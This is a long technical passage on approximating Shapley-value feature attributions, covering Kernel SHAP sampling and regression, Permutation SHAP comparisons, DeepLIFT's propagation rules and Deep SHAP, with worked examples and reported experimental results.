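With 20 features and a budget of 2,088 coalitions, sizes 1 and 19 would receive about 620 draws for their 40 coalitions, so the explainer evaluates all 40. From the remaining budget, sizes 2 and 18 would receive about 456 draws for 380 coalitions, so it evaluates these too. Sizes 3 and 17 would receive only about 337 draws for 2,280 coalitions, so the explainer samples at random from sizes 3 through 17. The 420 enumerated coalitions hold 45% of the total kernel weight and add no sampling error.

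When the random part draws the same coalition twice, the explainer increases the weight of the existing row in the regression instead of running the model again, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. Sampling without replacement avoids repeats. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) developed a version of this, but the method performed about as well as an improved Kernel SHAP in the R package shapr that allows repeats.

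### Paired coalitions

Most implementations also add the complement $\bar S$ of every coalition $S$ they draw, so that each feature is present in exactly half of the sample. The regression shows what a pair contributes. The attributions in $S$ and those in $\bar S$ have a fixed total, so both rows are about one unknown, the sum of the attributions in $S$. The two rows have equal weight, and together they fit best when

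$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(\bar S)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side averages what the features in $S$ add when they come first and what they add when they come last. If their contribution grows steadily with the number of features already present, this average removes the effect of position.

In an experiment with eight datasets, Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. Part of the reason is that pairing implicitly fits pairwise terms, which *PolySHAP* proves for any value function given enough coalitions.

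### Too few coalitions, and regularisation

The attributions have $M-1$ degrees of freedom once their sum is fixed, and a sample that is too small leaves some attributions undetermined. Suppose the sample for the three-way product contains only the pair {1} and {2, 3}. The regression gives feature 1 an attribution of 1/2 and features 2 and 3 a combined 1/2, but any split between those two fits equally well. Adding the pair {2} and {1, 3} makes the solution unique, at (1/2, 1/2, 0), but it is still wrong. The constraint makes the total correct in both cases, so for Kernel SHAP too, local accuracy is not evidence that the sample is sufficient.

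Regularisation is one way to reduce the number of coalitions needed. The SHAP library offers an L1 penalty (the lasso), which adds a term to the regression loss proportional to the sum of the absolute attributions. This pushes small attributions to zero and leaves fewer to estimate. It works well if most features have no effect on the prediction.

The penalty can also remove real effects. With (0, 4) as the only reference, the Shapley values of the running example are (1.5, −0.5). Adding $\lambda(|\phi_1|+|\phi_2|)$ to the objective changes the solution to $(1.5-\lambda,\,-0.5+\lambda)$ for $\lambda$ up to 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the solution is (1, 0), so the negative contribution of $x_2$ disappears even though the regression used every coalition. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies Kernel SHAP to banks' financial forecasts, therefore requires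 an unregularised regression for exactness. It also recommends saving the sampled coalitions and the regression design so that an auditor can reproduce the attributions.

### Bias, variance and when to stop

For some time it was unclear whether Kernel SHAP is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Its solution multiplies the inverse of a matrix by a vector of sampled outputs. Both depend on the same random sample, which makes the average of their product hard to calculate. Covert and Lee (2021) addressed this in *Improving KernelSHAP* with a second estimator that uses the matrix's exact average over all coalitions, which they could calculate because the matrix does not depend on the model. Only the vector is random, so this estimator is provably unbiased.

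Covert and Lee ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income model. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version. They then explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets and measured how many samples each version needed to reach the same mean squared error. The table shows the results relative to the best version:

| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
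|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |

Pairing made the original about nine times faster on average. The unbiased version was far slower on every dataset, with or without pairing. Additive models help explain the gap, because the original regression fits them perfectly on any sufficiently large sample and gives an exact answer, while the unbiased version still has sampling error. The unbiased version is useful for theory, but there is little reason to use it to explain predictions.

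Covert and Lee also proposed a stopping rule. While it runs, the explainer computes separate estimates from smaller batches of coalitions and uses their spread to estimate the standard deviation of each attribution's overall estimate. It stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions.

The variance is roughly proportional to $1/n$ after $n$ samples, so the same numbers can be used to forecast how many samples are needed. If the ratio is 5% after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 25,000. In the paper's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high and improved as sampling continued. The $1/n$ rate can be proved for the unbiased version but has only been observed empirically for the original. The rule fails if all features have the same Shapley value, as in the three-way product, because the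 true gap is then zero.

### Better weights and better sampling probabilities

Repeated draws also distort the regression weights. Two coalitions of the same size should have the same weight, but if one is drawn three times and the other once, the first counts three times as much. Olsen and Jullum replace these random counts with deterministic weights for the sampled coalitions. On simulated and real tabular data, their best procedure needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP for the same accuracy. These reductions matter because they used the conditional expectation, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for each coalition.

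Musco and Witter changed the sampling probabilities instead. The leverage score of a row in a regression measures how much that row can influence the fit, and sampling rows in proportion to their scores gives strong guarantees. Computing the scores normally requires the whole matrix, which here has about $2^M$ rows. Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition of size $s$ is $1/\binom{M}{s}$. Each size from 1 to $M-1$ is therefore equally likely, so the algorithm only has to draw a size, then a random coalition of that size.

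Leverage SHAP also corrects the regression weights for the new sampling probabilities. With 20 features, coalitions of sizes 1 and 19 together get about 11% of the draws instead of 30%, before any enumeration. For a fixed probability of failure, on the order of $M\log M+M/\varepsilon$ coalitions are enough to bring the regression error within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

This guarantee is about the fit, and how tightly it bounds the error of the attributions depends on the model being explained. The squared error of the attributions is at most $\varepsilon\gamma$ times their squared length, where $\gamma$ is large if a linear model fits the coalition values poorly. On the four datasets small enough to calculate $\gamma$, it was below 1 for at least three quarters of the predictions.

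No sampling method can guarantee a small relative error for every feature of every model. Musco and Witter point out that a value function may be zero for all coalitions except one, and an estimator that doesn't sample this coalition gives the same result as it would for a function that is always zero.

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets with between 4 and about 100 features, using tree models whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. With budgets from 5 to 160 coalitions per feature, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP on average, excluding cases where both methods enumerated every coalition. Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for the original Kernel SHAP too.

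### Kernel SHAP compared with permutation sampling

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP as a more efficient alternative to earlier sampling methods, and tested this claim on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. They used Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling values and LIME to estimate one feature's attribution for a single input to each tree, repeating the estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP's estimates converged near the true value with fewer model evaluations, while LIME's could converge to a clearly different value.

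The experiment doesn't show that Kernel SHAP is better than Permutation SHAP. It compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling values (Štrumbelj and Kononenko's IME), which estimates each feature separately and so doesn't reuse model runs as Permutation SHAP does. Kernel SHAP also used a lasso, which suits a tree that uses only 3 of its 100 features. The test was also small, covering one feature of one input for each tree.

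Olsen and Jullum argue that regression should still be more efficient, because every coalition value affects every attribution. But a regression on the coalitions from one pass of Permutation SHAP returns exactly the Permutation SHAP estimate, for any model and any number of features. One pass evaluates a chain of coalitions, each containing one more feature than the last, along with their complements. This gives $M-1$ pairs for $M-1$ unknowns, so the regression can satisfy the paired-coalition equation exactly for every pair. Subtracting successive equations then gives each feature's attribution as the average of its forward and reverse credits, which is also its Permutation SHAP estimate.

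The two methods differ only when they combine several passes. Take two passes on the three-way product, one with feature 2 in the middle and one with feature 3 in the middle:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP, average of both passes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regression, repeated coalitions counted twice | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Regression, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

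Together, the two passes cover all six partial coalitions, and the pair {1} and {2, 3} appears twice. Regression makes better use of the same model runs, and it becomes exact once the repeated pair is counted only once. Olsen and Jullum's weights address this kind of error. But regression can spread errors between unrelated features, because it lacks the additive recovery of Permutation SHAP.

Musco and Witter's experiments include a direct comparison of the two explainers in the SHAP library. The budget was ten coalitions per feature, or about five passes of Permutation SHAP, and the error was the squared distance from the true attributions divided by their squared length. These are the errors over 100 runs, in thousandths:

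| Dataset | Kernel, mean | Permutation, mean | Kernel, median | Permutation, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Diabetes | 7.9 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Adult | 10.4 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Correlated | 11.7 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Independent | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| NHANES | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Communities | 23.1 | 29.1 | 16.1 | 17.0 |

A value of 4 corresponds to an error of about 6% of the length of the attribution vector. Kernel SHAP has the lower mean error on five of the seven datasets, and Permutation SHAP has the lower median on six. Permutation SHAP was therefore slightly more accurate in a typical run, but its worst runs raised its mean error. The eighth dataset, IRIS, has only four features, so the budget covered all 16 coalitions and Kernel SHAP was exact. Permutation SHAP still had a mean error of 5.6 there because it drew feature orders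 at random.

Most of these differences are small, so I would not choose between the two explainers based on them. The details of the sampler matter more. Musco and Witter's own simple Kernel SHAP, which uses pairing but not enumeration, had a lower mean error than the library's version on five of the seven datasets, and Leverage SHAP had a lower mean and median error than both library explainers on all seven. The tests used only tree models with a maximum depth of four, which limits interactions to four features per tree, so the ranking could be different for neural networks.

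### Newer estimators

*SIM-Shapley*, by Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), replaces the single large regression with a series of small ones. Each step draws a small batch of coalitions, solves a regression with a penalty on large updates, and blends the result with the previous estimate. On a bicycle rental dataset, it took 8.5 seconds per explanation, compared with 12.6 for Kernel SHAP, and their attributions had a correlation of 0.96.

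The abstract reports savings of up to 85%, but that figure matches a comparison with SAGE, a method that explains a model's performance over a whole dataset. Fan and colleagues also treat Kernel SHAP's output as the ground truth, so their tests can show that SIM-Shapley is faster but not that it is more accurate. Their value function measures the model's loss, so the attributions explain how wrong a prediction is rather than the prediction itself.

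Several other methods fit a more flexible model than a linear one to the coalition values, then compute the fitted model's Shapley values. *PolySHAP* adds products of the presence switches $z_i$ to the linear model and divides each product's coefficient equally among its features. For the three-way product, the coefficient of $z_1z_2z_3$ is 1, so each feature gets 1/3. The added products make the regression larger. With 20 features, a regression with all pairs and triples has 1,350 coefficients, and the explainer needs more coalitions than that.

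In tests on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features, *PolySHAP* improved on paired Kernel SHAP only when it included three-way terms, since pairing already accounts for two-way terms. The improvement was modest with 60 or more features, where the budget allowed only a small share of the possible triples.

RegressionMSR uses an ensemble of decision trees as the flexible model. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which uses RegressionMSR to measure confounding in causal studies, explains that the method computes the Shapley values of the fitted trees, then estimates the Shapley values of the remaining error by random sampling and adds them as a correction. This correction makes the estimates converge to the true values even if the trees fit poorly. In the tests reported in *PolySHAP*, only RegressionMSR matched that paper's method. However, it did poorly on one synthetic problem, and the tabular problems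 favoured it because the models to be explained were also made of trees.

All these methods choose coalitions by rules fixed in advance. *ShapleyOG* (2026) notes that existing sampling schemes also treat all features alike, so they distinguish coalitions only by size. An adaptive method can use earlier outputs to choose which coalition to evaluate next. *ShapleyOG* does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each untested coalition along with its uncertainty. *ShaplEIG* (2026) combines a Gaussian process with Bayesian experimental design, which selects the evaluations expected to be most informative. Adaptive selection takes extra computation at each step, so it best suits models that are slow to run.

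## DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference through a network

Unlike Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) uses a neural network's internal computations. It runs the network once on the input and once on a reference, then traces the difference between the two outputs back through the layers in a single pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje designed it to fix two failures of gradients, and described it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

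### Saturation and thresholds

The first failure is saturation, which occurs in a network with the output $y=1-h$, where $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. The output rises with $x_1+x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero for both inputs, because a slight change leaves the sum well above 1. Setting one input to 0 also leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives both inputs zero importance too. Yet the inputs must account for the output's rise from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1).

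The second failure occurs at thresholds. The attribution method gradient × input multiplies each input by the output's slope with respect to that input. For $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, the slope is 0 at $x=9.9$, so the attribution is 0. At $x=10.1$ the slope is 1 and the attribution jumps to 10.1, although the output is only 0.1. The missing −10 comes from the bias, which is a constant in the neuron's sum and not a feature.

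Both problems arise because a gradient describes the function at one point. DeepLIFT compares two points.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Running the network on the reference gives every neuron a reference activation. If a neuron $t$ has activation $t$ on the input and $t^0$ on the reference, its difference-from-reference is $\Delta t=t-t^0$. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the neurons $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of an earlier layer. The contribution $C_{x_i t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that it assigns to $\Delta x_i$, and the contributions must satisfy

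$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{x_i t}=\Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. When $t$ is the output and the $x_i$ are the input features, summation-to-delta is the same as local accuracy with a single reference.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

$$m_{x_i t}=\frac{C_{x_i t}}{\Delta x_i}$$

It plays the role of a slope, but over the whole distance from the reference. Between layers, multipliers combine as slopes do in backpropagation. If the $x_i$ affect $t$ only through a middle layer $y_1,\dots,y_k$, then

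$$m_{x_i t}=\sum_{j} m_{x_i y_j}\,m_{y_j t}$$

Under this chain rule, the input contributions still sum to $\Delta t$. Multiplying each input's multiplier by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over $i$ gives $\sum_j m_{y_j t}\sum_i m_{x_i y_j}\Delta x_i$. The inner sum is $\Delta y_j$ by summation-to-delta for the first layer, and $\sum_j m_{y_j t}\Delta y_j$ is $\Delta t$ by summation-to-delta for the second. DeepLIFT therefore needs only one rule for each type of step, and a single backward pass then gives the multipliers of all inputs.

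Unlike the chain rule in calculus, which is a theorem about slopes, the chain rule for multipliers is a definition. Shrikumar and colleagues chose it because it makes the inputs' contributions add up to the output's difference from its reference value.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to weighted sums, including convolutions. For $z=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the bias $b$ is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels and $\Delta z=\sum_i w_i\Delta x_i$. The contribution of $x_i$ is $w_i\Delta x_i$, and its multiplier is the weight $w_i$.

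The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of one number, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. If $y=f(z)$, then $z$ is the only possible source of the change in $y$, so its contribution is all of $\Delta y$ and its multiplier is

$$m_{zy}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, this ratio is numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT instead uses the ordinary slope, which the ratio approaches.

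These two rules fix both failures. In the saturated network, with reference (0, 0), the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature has the multiplier (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2 and contributes 1/2. For the threshold at 10, with reference 0, the contribution of $x$ is the change in the output. It is 0 at $x=9.9$ and 0.1 at $x=10.1$, with no jump at the threshold.

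### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can give one input all the credit for the output of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, even though the function depends on both. As a network, the function is $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (3, 2), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The feature $x_1$ reaches the output directly with weight 1 and through the ReLU with weight −1. These cancel, so Rescale gives $x_1$ a contribution of 0. The feature $x_2$ has a multiplier of 1 and a contribution of 2.

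The exact Shapley values are (1, 1), because the minimum stays at 0 until both features are present. Rescale misses this interaction because it uses only the net input of the ReLU, which is 1 (+3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$). Without $x_1$, the −2 would have had no effect on the ReLU, but a single ratio for the whole neuron can't represent that.

The RevealCancel rule keeps the two parts separate. It splits the change in a neuron's input into a positive part $\Delta z^+$, the sum of all terms $w_i\Delta x_i$ above zero, and a negative part $\Delta z^-$, the sum of those below zero. It then divides the change in the output between these parts:

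$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[f(z^0+\Delta z^+)-f(z^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(z^0+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-f(z^0+\Delta z^-)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta y^-=\tfrac12\bigl[f(z^0+\Delta z^-)-f(z^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-f(z^0+\Delta z^+)\bigr]$$

Each line averages the effect of adding one part first and adding it second. These averages are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. The multipliers are $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$.

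For the minimum, $z^0=0$, $\Delta z^+=3$ and $\Delta z^-=-2$. The positive part gets $\tfrac12(3-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=2$, and the negative part gets $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-3)=-1$. The output subtracts the ReLU, so $x_1$ contributes 3 − 2 = 1 and $x_2$ contributes 0 + 1 = 1. RevealCancel gives (1, 1), the exact Shapley values.

In deeper networks, a hidden neuron passes on both the positive and negative parts of its change. The Linear rule sends them through the weights, and a negative weight flips their signs. If the two parts cancel exactly, the neuron's total change is zero and has no sign. DeepLIFT then counts half of the weight towards the next neuron's positive part and half towards its negative part, so that the contributions that cancelled aren't lost.

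RevealCancel still only approximates Shapley values, because it treats all inputs that push in the same direction as one player. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at (1, 2) with reference (0, 0), neither feature alone gets the sum $x_1+x_2$ above 2, but together they raise the output to 1, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Both changes are positive, so RevealCancel groups them and, like Rescale, divides the output in proportion to the changes, which gives (1/3, 2/3).

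Whether (0, 2) is wrong for the minimum is also debatable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, discuss the same function and call the choice between crediting only the smaller input and splitting the credit "somewhat subjective". Rescale fails to approximate Shapley values here, but someone who wants to know which input limits the output may prefer its answer, since the smaller input is the one that does.

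### When Rescale is the better choice

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale for neurons whose small inputs are only noise. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$ and receives +3 and −2, against a reference of 0. The total of 1 is below the threshold of 2, so the neuron doesn't fire on either the input or the reference, and Rescale assigns 0 to both parts. RevealCancel also considers the +3 without the −2, which would have made the neuron fire, and assigns +0.5 and −0.5. Those numbers show two effects that cancelled each other if the inputs are meaningful, but if the inputs are noise, RevealCancel adds that noise to the features' scores.

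### Logits or probabilities

A classifier usually ends with a sigmoid or softmax function that turns raw scores, the logits, into probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logits rather than the probabilities. Their example is a sigmoid of $x_1+x_2$ with reference (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, so $x_1$ contributes 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is also almost 1, but the two features contribute 0.25 each. The contribution of $x_1$ to the probability has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100, which makes attributions for different inputs hard to compare.

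With softmax, the logits have a problem of their own. A feature that raises the logits of all classes by 2 gets a contribution of 2 to each class but doesn't change any probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The remedy is to subtract a feature's mean contribution over all $n$ classes from its contribution to each class $c$:

$$C'_{x c}=C_{x c}-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}C_{x k}$$

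For this feature, the adjusted contributions are all 0.

### The digit experiment

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. They did this for 1,000 images of the original digit.

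DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than the other methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input, did about as well as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer from this that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems on MNIST. RevealCancel's advantage therefore presumably comes from handling effects that cancel inside a neuron. Guided Backpropagation did badly at telling digits apart. It works like an ordinary gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, so it can miss the pixels that count against a digit.

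The test erases pixels by setting them to black, which is the background color and was also DeepLIFT's reference, so it favors methods that measure differences from black. Integrated gradients used the same reference, though, so this can't explain why RevealCancel did better than integrated gradients. The more serious limitation is that the test covers only one small network on one easy dataset.

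### The DNA experiment

The second experiment used simulated DNA, where the right answer is known in advance. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of short patterns, called motifs, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect both together. The reference was the expected frequency of each letter, 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G, rather than a real sequence.

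For every test sequence, the experiment found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the attribution in each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores in the TAL1 task and low scores in the GATA1 task, with higher scores for stronger matches. In the task that requires both motifs, each motif should score higher when the other is present.

Each of the older methods failed somewhere:

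- Guided Backpropagation, multiplied by the difference from the reference, gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task and didn't show that the two motifs work together.
- Gradient × input had a sudden jump in its scores at a certain match strength and hardly distinguished between matches above it, so weak matches could get very high scores. This is the threshold problem in a trained network.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale, along with gradient × input, sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less in the task that requires both motifs.

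RevealCancel had no such misses, but using it on every layer, which worked best for digits, made the DNA attributions noisy. The best combination here was Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, so the inputs of a detector that doesn't fire are mostly noise. The fully connected layer combines the detectors, and the interactions matter there.

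This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. The experiments give no rule for choosing in advance, and a user with real data usually has no known motifs to check against. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) reports that version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software used the combination from the DNA experiment by default.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

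DeepLIFT is most closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP distributes the output itself rather than its difference from a reference. In its simplest form, each neuron passes its score back to its inputs in proportion to their terms $w_ix_i$ in the weighted sum. The sum also includes the bias, which absorbs some of the score. Koenen and Wright point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) that DeepLIFT avoids this loss because the bias cancels in the difference.

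*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows that this form of LRP equals gradient × input if all nonlinearities are ReLUs, and equals DeepLIFT with a reference of zero if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity maps 0 to 0. With biases, LRP and DeepLIFT can differ. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at $x = 10.1$, LRP and gradient × input both assign 10.1 to $x$, while DeepLIFT assigns 0.1.

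### Different attributions for the same function

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in their weights and layers. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give such networks the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Otherwise, attributions could depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach.

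DeepLIFT violates this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two networks in the table below at (3, 1), with reference (0, 0). The networks differ internally only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. Working through the rules by hand gives these attributions:

| Network | Rescale | RevealCancel | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
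| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In the first network, the threshold of 1 is in the outer ReLU. Its input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ReLU halves the contributions of both features, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the threshold is in the inner ReLU for $x_1$, so it reduces only that feature's contribution, from 3 to 2. The outer ReLU then leaves both contributions unchanged.

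Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for slopes but not in general for finite differences. It does hold for finite differences along a single path of neurons with one input each, because the intermediate differences cancel. It fails when a neuron combines several inputs. The total change then doesn't determine each input's share, and DeepLIFT decides the shares neuron by neuron.

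RevealCancel gives the right answer for both of these networks, but it isn't invariant either. For the earlier function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at (1, 2), it gave (1/3, 2/3). If the network instead computes $x_1$ as $2x_1-x_1$, using two separate neurons, the final ReLU receives a positive part of 4 and a negative part of −1 instead of a positive part of 3. The attributions then change to (1/4, 3/4).

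Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje concede the point in their 2018 paper and say that DeepLIFT may therefore not always be the best choice, but they defend it on practical grounds. On the MNIST network, they reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from the reference to their reference activations, then checked how well the neurons' contributions predicted the change in the top class's logit relative to the mean of all classes. DeepLIFT with its default rules had an average error 8% lower than integrated gradients in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. It took 15 seconds, against 564 for integrated gradients with ten steps, although better batching would have made integrated gradients faster.

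With Rescale alone, the error was almost the same as for integrated gradients. This fits a theorem in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) that the two methods agree within a single layer. The improvement therefore came from RevealCancel. The experiment supports using DeepLIFT, but it doesn't resolve the objection, since a method can predict such changes well in one network and still give different attributions for an equivalent network.

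It is unclear how much this matters in trained networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an extreme case for a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Adding neurons whose effects cancel in the next layer left the outputs of VGG19, a large image classifier, unchanged but moved nearly all of the attribution to image regions with no connection to the output. However, the network was altered deliberately, and the case concerned LRP rather than DeepLIFT.

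### Methods that ignore the later layers

DeepLIFT belongs to a group of methods that replace the gradient with their own score and send it backwards through the network. A more basic defect of several of these methods is that their explanations depend too little on the weights of the last layers. Replacing those weights with random numbers completely changes the predictions, so it should change the explanations too, but Guided Backpropagation's explanations barely change.

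Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same defect in most of this group, including the common versions of LRP. They tested a small network and two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images. The affected methods also gave nearly the same explanation whichever class they were explaining. In one example, the LRP map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles Spaniel".

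The cause is easiest to see in methods that pass back only positive scores. At each layer, these methods multiply the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes every starting vector towards the same direction. Suppose each layer applies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with a cosine similarity of 0. After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.8. After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997. The network's last layers therefore have little effect on the scores at the input, apart from the scores' overall size.

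Sixt and colleagues measured this effect by propagating pairs of random vectors back through the network and comparing them along the way. The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for almost all methods. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the simplest form of LRP, which the researchers count as a gradient method because it equals gradient × input in such networks.

"When Explanations Lie" attributes DeepLIFT's success in the convergence test to its Linear rule, under which negative weights turn positive parts into negative ones and vice versa. When DeepLIFT was modified to keep the two parts separate, its vectors did converge. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the change affected only the suspected cause. However, passing the test is a minimum requirement, and plain gradients also pass it despite their problems with saturation.

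### Layers the rules do not cover

The three rules cover weighted sums and functions of one number. Shrikumar and colleagues left recurrent networks and maximum operations, such as max pooling, as open questions. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT with Rescale fails in recurrent networks that multiply activations. If DeepLIFT uses a product's ordinary slopes, as in their formulation, the contributions for $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with reference (0, 0) add up to 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the actual change of 6, which violates summation-to-delta.

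Products are common in newer networks too, since attention layers multiply activations by weights that also depend on the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists attention, group normalisation and concatenation among the operations for which Rescale and integrated gradients can give different results.

The available software also limits the choice of rule. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, supports only the Rescale rule, according to its *DeepLift* documentation, so its users can't apply the combination that worked best on DNA. The original code, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, supports the original experiments, but its developers tested the current version with TensorFlow 1.14.0 and refer users of other versions to other implementations. The R package innsight offers both rules.

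## Deep SHAP, or DeepLIFT averaged over background data

Deep SHAP runs DeepLIFT once against each row of the background data and averages the results. The number of backward passes depends on the number of rows, not features, so the method is practical for images and other inputs with thousands of features. Its attributions only approximate Shapley values, and unlike with Permutation SHAP and Kernel SHAP, extra computation does not remove the error. For the running example, Deep SHAP gives (0.6, 0.4) instead of the exact (1.0, 0.0).

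### DeepLIFT as a linearised network

Shortly before SHAP got its name, Lundberg and Lee (2016) pointed out in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that DeepLIFT's contributions are the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the background average. DeepLIFT computes a multiplier times the distance from a reference. If the reference is the average input, this is the same formula, with multipliers in place of coefficients.

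Almost any set of attributions with the right total can be written as multipliers times distances, and so as the Shapley values of some linear function. This property by itself therefore does little to recommend a method, whose merit depends on how it chooses the linear function. Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's choices intuitive but arbitrary, and proposed to derive them from the Shapley values of the network's individual components.

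A reviewer of the 2017 SHAP paper noted that DeepLIFT's developers had already used early versions of the work to justify improvements to their own method (NeurIPS, 2017).

### Shapley values of components

A network consists of simple components, such as weighted sums, activation functions and maximum operations. The 2017 construction computes Shapley values for each component separately, as if its inputs were the features and its output were the prediction. For a component $h$ with inputs $y_1,\dots,y_k$, each Shapley value becomes a multiplier:

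$$m_{y_j h}=\frac{\phi_j(h,y)}{y_j-\mathrm{E}[y_j]}$$

The multipliers then pass backwards through the network by DeepLIFT's chain rule. If the features $x_i$ reach the output $f$ through a layer of neurons $y_j$, the attribution is

$$\phi_i(f,x)\approx\Bigl(\sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\,m_{y_j f}\Bigr)\bigl(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i]\bigr)$$

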